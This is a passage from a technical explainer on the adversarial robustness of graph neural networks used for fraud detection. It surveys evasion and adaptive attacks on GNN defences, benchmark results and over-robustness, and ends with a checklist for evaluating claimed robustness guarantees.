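Zhang and colleagues built an evasion attack, Prob-PGD, on the filter formula, which the error doesn't affect. Its objective is to maximize ⟨K, E_gᵀE_g⟩ within an edge budget. It estimates K from the graph's features and uses no labels. They compared it with random edits and with Kenlay and colleagues' attack, whose objective is the worst-case change. The table shows the average accuracy of ten trained networks in percent. GCN is the graph convolutional network, and the GIN variant is the simplified graph isomorphism network described earlier.

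| Dataset and network | No edits | Random edits | Worst-case attack | Prob-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, GCN | 70.0 | 73.2 | 69.2 | 42.9 |
| MUTAG, GIN variant | 82.9 | 70.5 | 76.3 | 76.6 |
| ENZYMES, GCN | 56.3 | 49.6 | 52.6 | 44.3 |
| ENZYMES, GIN variant | 56.8 | 45.8 | 39.8 | 36.8 |
| Cora, GCN | 80.1 | 78.3 | 78.5 | 77.9 |
| Cora, GIN variant | 74.9 | 71.8 | 73.8 | 56.7 |

The most striking result is that the GCN on MUTAG lost 27 points under Prob-PGD but less than one under the worst-case attack. The main text gives the budget as 5% of edges, but the experimental details define it as at most 5% of n², where n is the number of nodes. This allows 16 edits to an 18-atom molecule, which has only about 20 bonds. The result therefore shows what happens when an attacker changes much of the graph. The test set also had only about 38 molecules.

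The only exception among the nine combinations that Zhang and colleagues tested, some of which used a third network similar to the GCN, is the GIN variant on MUTAG. Random edits reduced its accuracy more than Prob-PGD did, even though Prob-PGD changed the output more than three times as much. Here too, the total change in the output did not reliably indicate how many classifications changed.

On Cora, the GCN lost 2.2 points under a budget of 1,000 edits, equal to about 18% of the graph's links. It lost 1.8 points to random edits. The small loss under attack is weak evidence that the GCN is robust, because Prob-PGD's objective includes neither the labels nor the margins. An attack aimed at the GCN's predictions could do more damage with the same budget.

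The average-case formula is not a certificate either, because a guarantee requires the maximum total change over all permitted sets of edits. When K comes from the actual features, the formula gives the exact total change for one given set, but Prob-PGD doesn't prove that the set it finds causes the largest change.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for features drawn at random, the squared change has at most a 1% chance of being at least 100 times its expected value. This bound holds for edits fixed before anyone sees the features, but an attacker can choose edits after seeing them.

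### Attacks adapted to a defence

A failed attack is more informative if the attacker took the defence into account. An adaptive attack uses full knowledge of the model, including its defences. Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defences for graph neural networks and found that almost none of the developers had tested theirs with adaptive attacks. Most had prepared attacks on an undefended network and then reused them on the defended one.

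"Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?" (Mujkanovic et al., 2022) tests seven defences, chosen before any experiments to cover the main approaches, using adaptive attacks designed for each. On the citation networks Cora-ML and CiteSeer, these attacks lowered measured robustness by about 40% on average compared with non-adaptive ones. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others improved on it little or not at all.

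The worst failure was SVD-GCN, a spectral defence that replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation because the edits made by an earlier attack, Nettack, mostly affected the high frequencies. Once the attack's objective took this filtering into account, accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% with a budget of 2% of the edges. The defence had relied on a property of Nettack's edits that other attacks didn't need to have. *GPromptShield* (2026) makes the same criticism of defences that identify malicious links by a single property, since an attacker can restrict the edits to links that look normal by that measure.

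Mujkanovic and colleagues also published the perturbed graphs from their attacks as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that fails the test isn't robust, but passing proves little. According to their analysis, SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the test had left out the graphs designed against SVD-GCN.

Some recent evaluations still use attacks that don't take the defence into account. In *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, Wang (2025) removed the 20% of links in CiteSeer that a spectral score rated as least robust. Wang selected the attack links using a network trained on the original graph, then added the same links to the pruned graph. Under attack, accuracy on the original graph fell from 68.4% to as low as 66.2%, while accuracy on the pruned graph stayed between 65.9% and 66.3%. Pruning alone had already reduced accuracy to 66.2%,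 the same drop that the strongest attack caused on the original graph. This test doesn't measure how the pruned graph would perform against links chosen with the pruning in mind.

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, with more than 453,000 experiments on six datasets. It reports that the choice of target nodes and the way the attacked model is trained can completely distort the results. Many earlier studies included few highly connected nodes, which are harder to attack. This matters for fraud graphs, where the average account or review can have hundreds of links.

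With a budget of one edit on Cora, six established attacks changed 26% to 32% of the GCN's correct predictions for the chosen targets. A simple baseline, which picks edits from node degrees and features, changed 13%. Against GNNGuard, a defence that filters links by the similarity of their endpoints, the same attacks changed only 7% to 8%, and the baseline changed 6%. On CiteSeer, none of the six attacks beat the baseline against GNNGuard.

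These low rates don't establish that GNNGuard is robust, because the attackers prepared their edits on a different network. GNNGuard was also one of the seven defences that proved weaker under adaptive attack. Ngo and colleagues did optimise one attack directly against the defended models and found only marginal differences. However, they left out attacks designed to get around a particular defence, because they wanted to study attackers who don't know which defence they face. A fraudster may well not know this, but a worst-case guarantee must also cover attackers who do.

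### When the verdict should change

The tests so far count every changed prediction as a failure, which assumes that the edits don't change the correct class. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, argue that this assumption often fails for graphs. If someone replaces all of a node's links, its new neighbourhood may be good evidence that it belongs to a different class. They call a classifier over-robust if it keeps an originally correct prediction after the edits have changed the correct class.

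To measure this, they generated graphs from a known random model, which let them calculate the most likely class of a node before and after any edit. The nodes had about four links each on average. In one setting, the best possible classifier was right 68.4% of the time from the features alone and 91.7% with the links as well. Linking a node to members of the other class changed its most likely class in this share of cases:

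| New links to the other class | Most likely class changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 25.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% |
| 4 | 66.6% |

A classifier certified against any three edits would therefore be wrong about almost half of these nodes after the three links were added. When features alone identified 97.5% of nodes correctly, three new links changed the most likely class in only 5.1% of cases. An edge budget can be reasonable on one graph and excessive on another, depending on how much of the evidence about a node's class comes from its links.

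Every graph neural network tested was over-robust when the links mattered, meaning that its prediction stayed the same even after edits had changed the most likely class. In a setting with weaker features and an attack budget equal to each node's degree, 30.3% of the GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness. Label propagation, which spreads known labels along the links, reduced this to 20.9% without lowering accuracy. Under Nettack, a stronger attack, the GCN's figure was 11.4%, so weak attacks exaggerate the problem. A network that ignores links can't be fooled by an edge edit, but it also can't respond when the links indicate that an account has changed.

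Real graphs have no known formula for the correct class, so the evidence from them is less direct. On Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues found that the GCN's typical prediction for a paper with one link survived more than ten edits, although their attack was weak. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *GJDNet* that, in graphs where similar nodes usually link to each other, attacks tend to link unlike nodes. Such edits can also change a node's most likely class, so in some successful attacks the network may have responded correctly to the changed links.

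Whether an account is fraudulent depends on who controls it and what they do with it. Suppose a thief has been using account t, and the rightful owner recovers it. The owner removes the two suspicious links and gains ten honest contacts over the next year. The account is now legitimate, but a certificate for 12 edits would guarantee that the detector still flags it.

A fraudster could make the same 12 edits to escape detection. If the features are also the same, the detector receives identical inputs in both cases and must give the same verdict, so it is wrong in one of them. The reverse problem occurs when a fraudster takes over an honest account, because a certificate then guarantees that the account stays unflagged. Gosch and colleagues mention the takeover of a social media account as a case where label propagation could help.

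The operator can reduce this conflict by limiting the budget to links that an attacker could plausibly fake between two reviews of the account. For example, it could treat links that established customers initiate as fixed and keep follows that anyone can buy as fragile. When a review confirms that an account has a new owner, the operator needs a way to override the old verdict.

### A checklist for a claimed guarantee

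- Identify the exact system that the guarantee covers, including its trained weights and any voting or smoothing step.
- Compare the permitted edits with what the attacker can do, including deletions, new accounts and the features of those accounts. Check whether the budget is a total or applies to each node.
- Check that the statement holds for every permitted graph and for the account's actual features, not just on average.
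- Put numbers into the bound, including any remainder term, and compare the result with the margin of an individual verdict.
- Count how many correctly flagged accounts or programs have a certificate at the budget that matters.
- Run attacks that know the defence and aim at the verdict, and report the strongest result next to the certified budget. Include well-connected targets and a simple baseline.
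- Test the code on tiny graphs where it is possible to check every edit. Investigate any successful attack inside the certified budget before relying on another certificate from the same system.
- Decide which changes in an account's links should change its verdict, and make sure that the budget doesn't include them.
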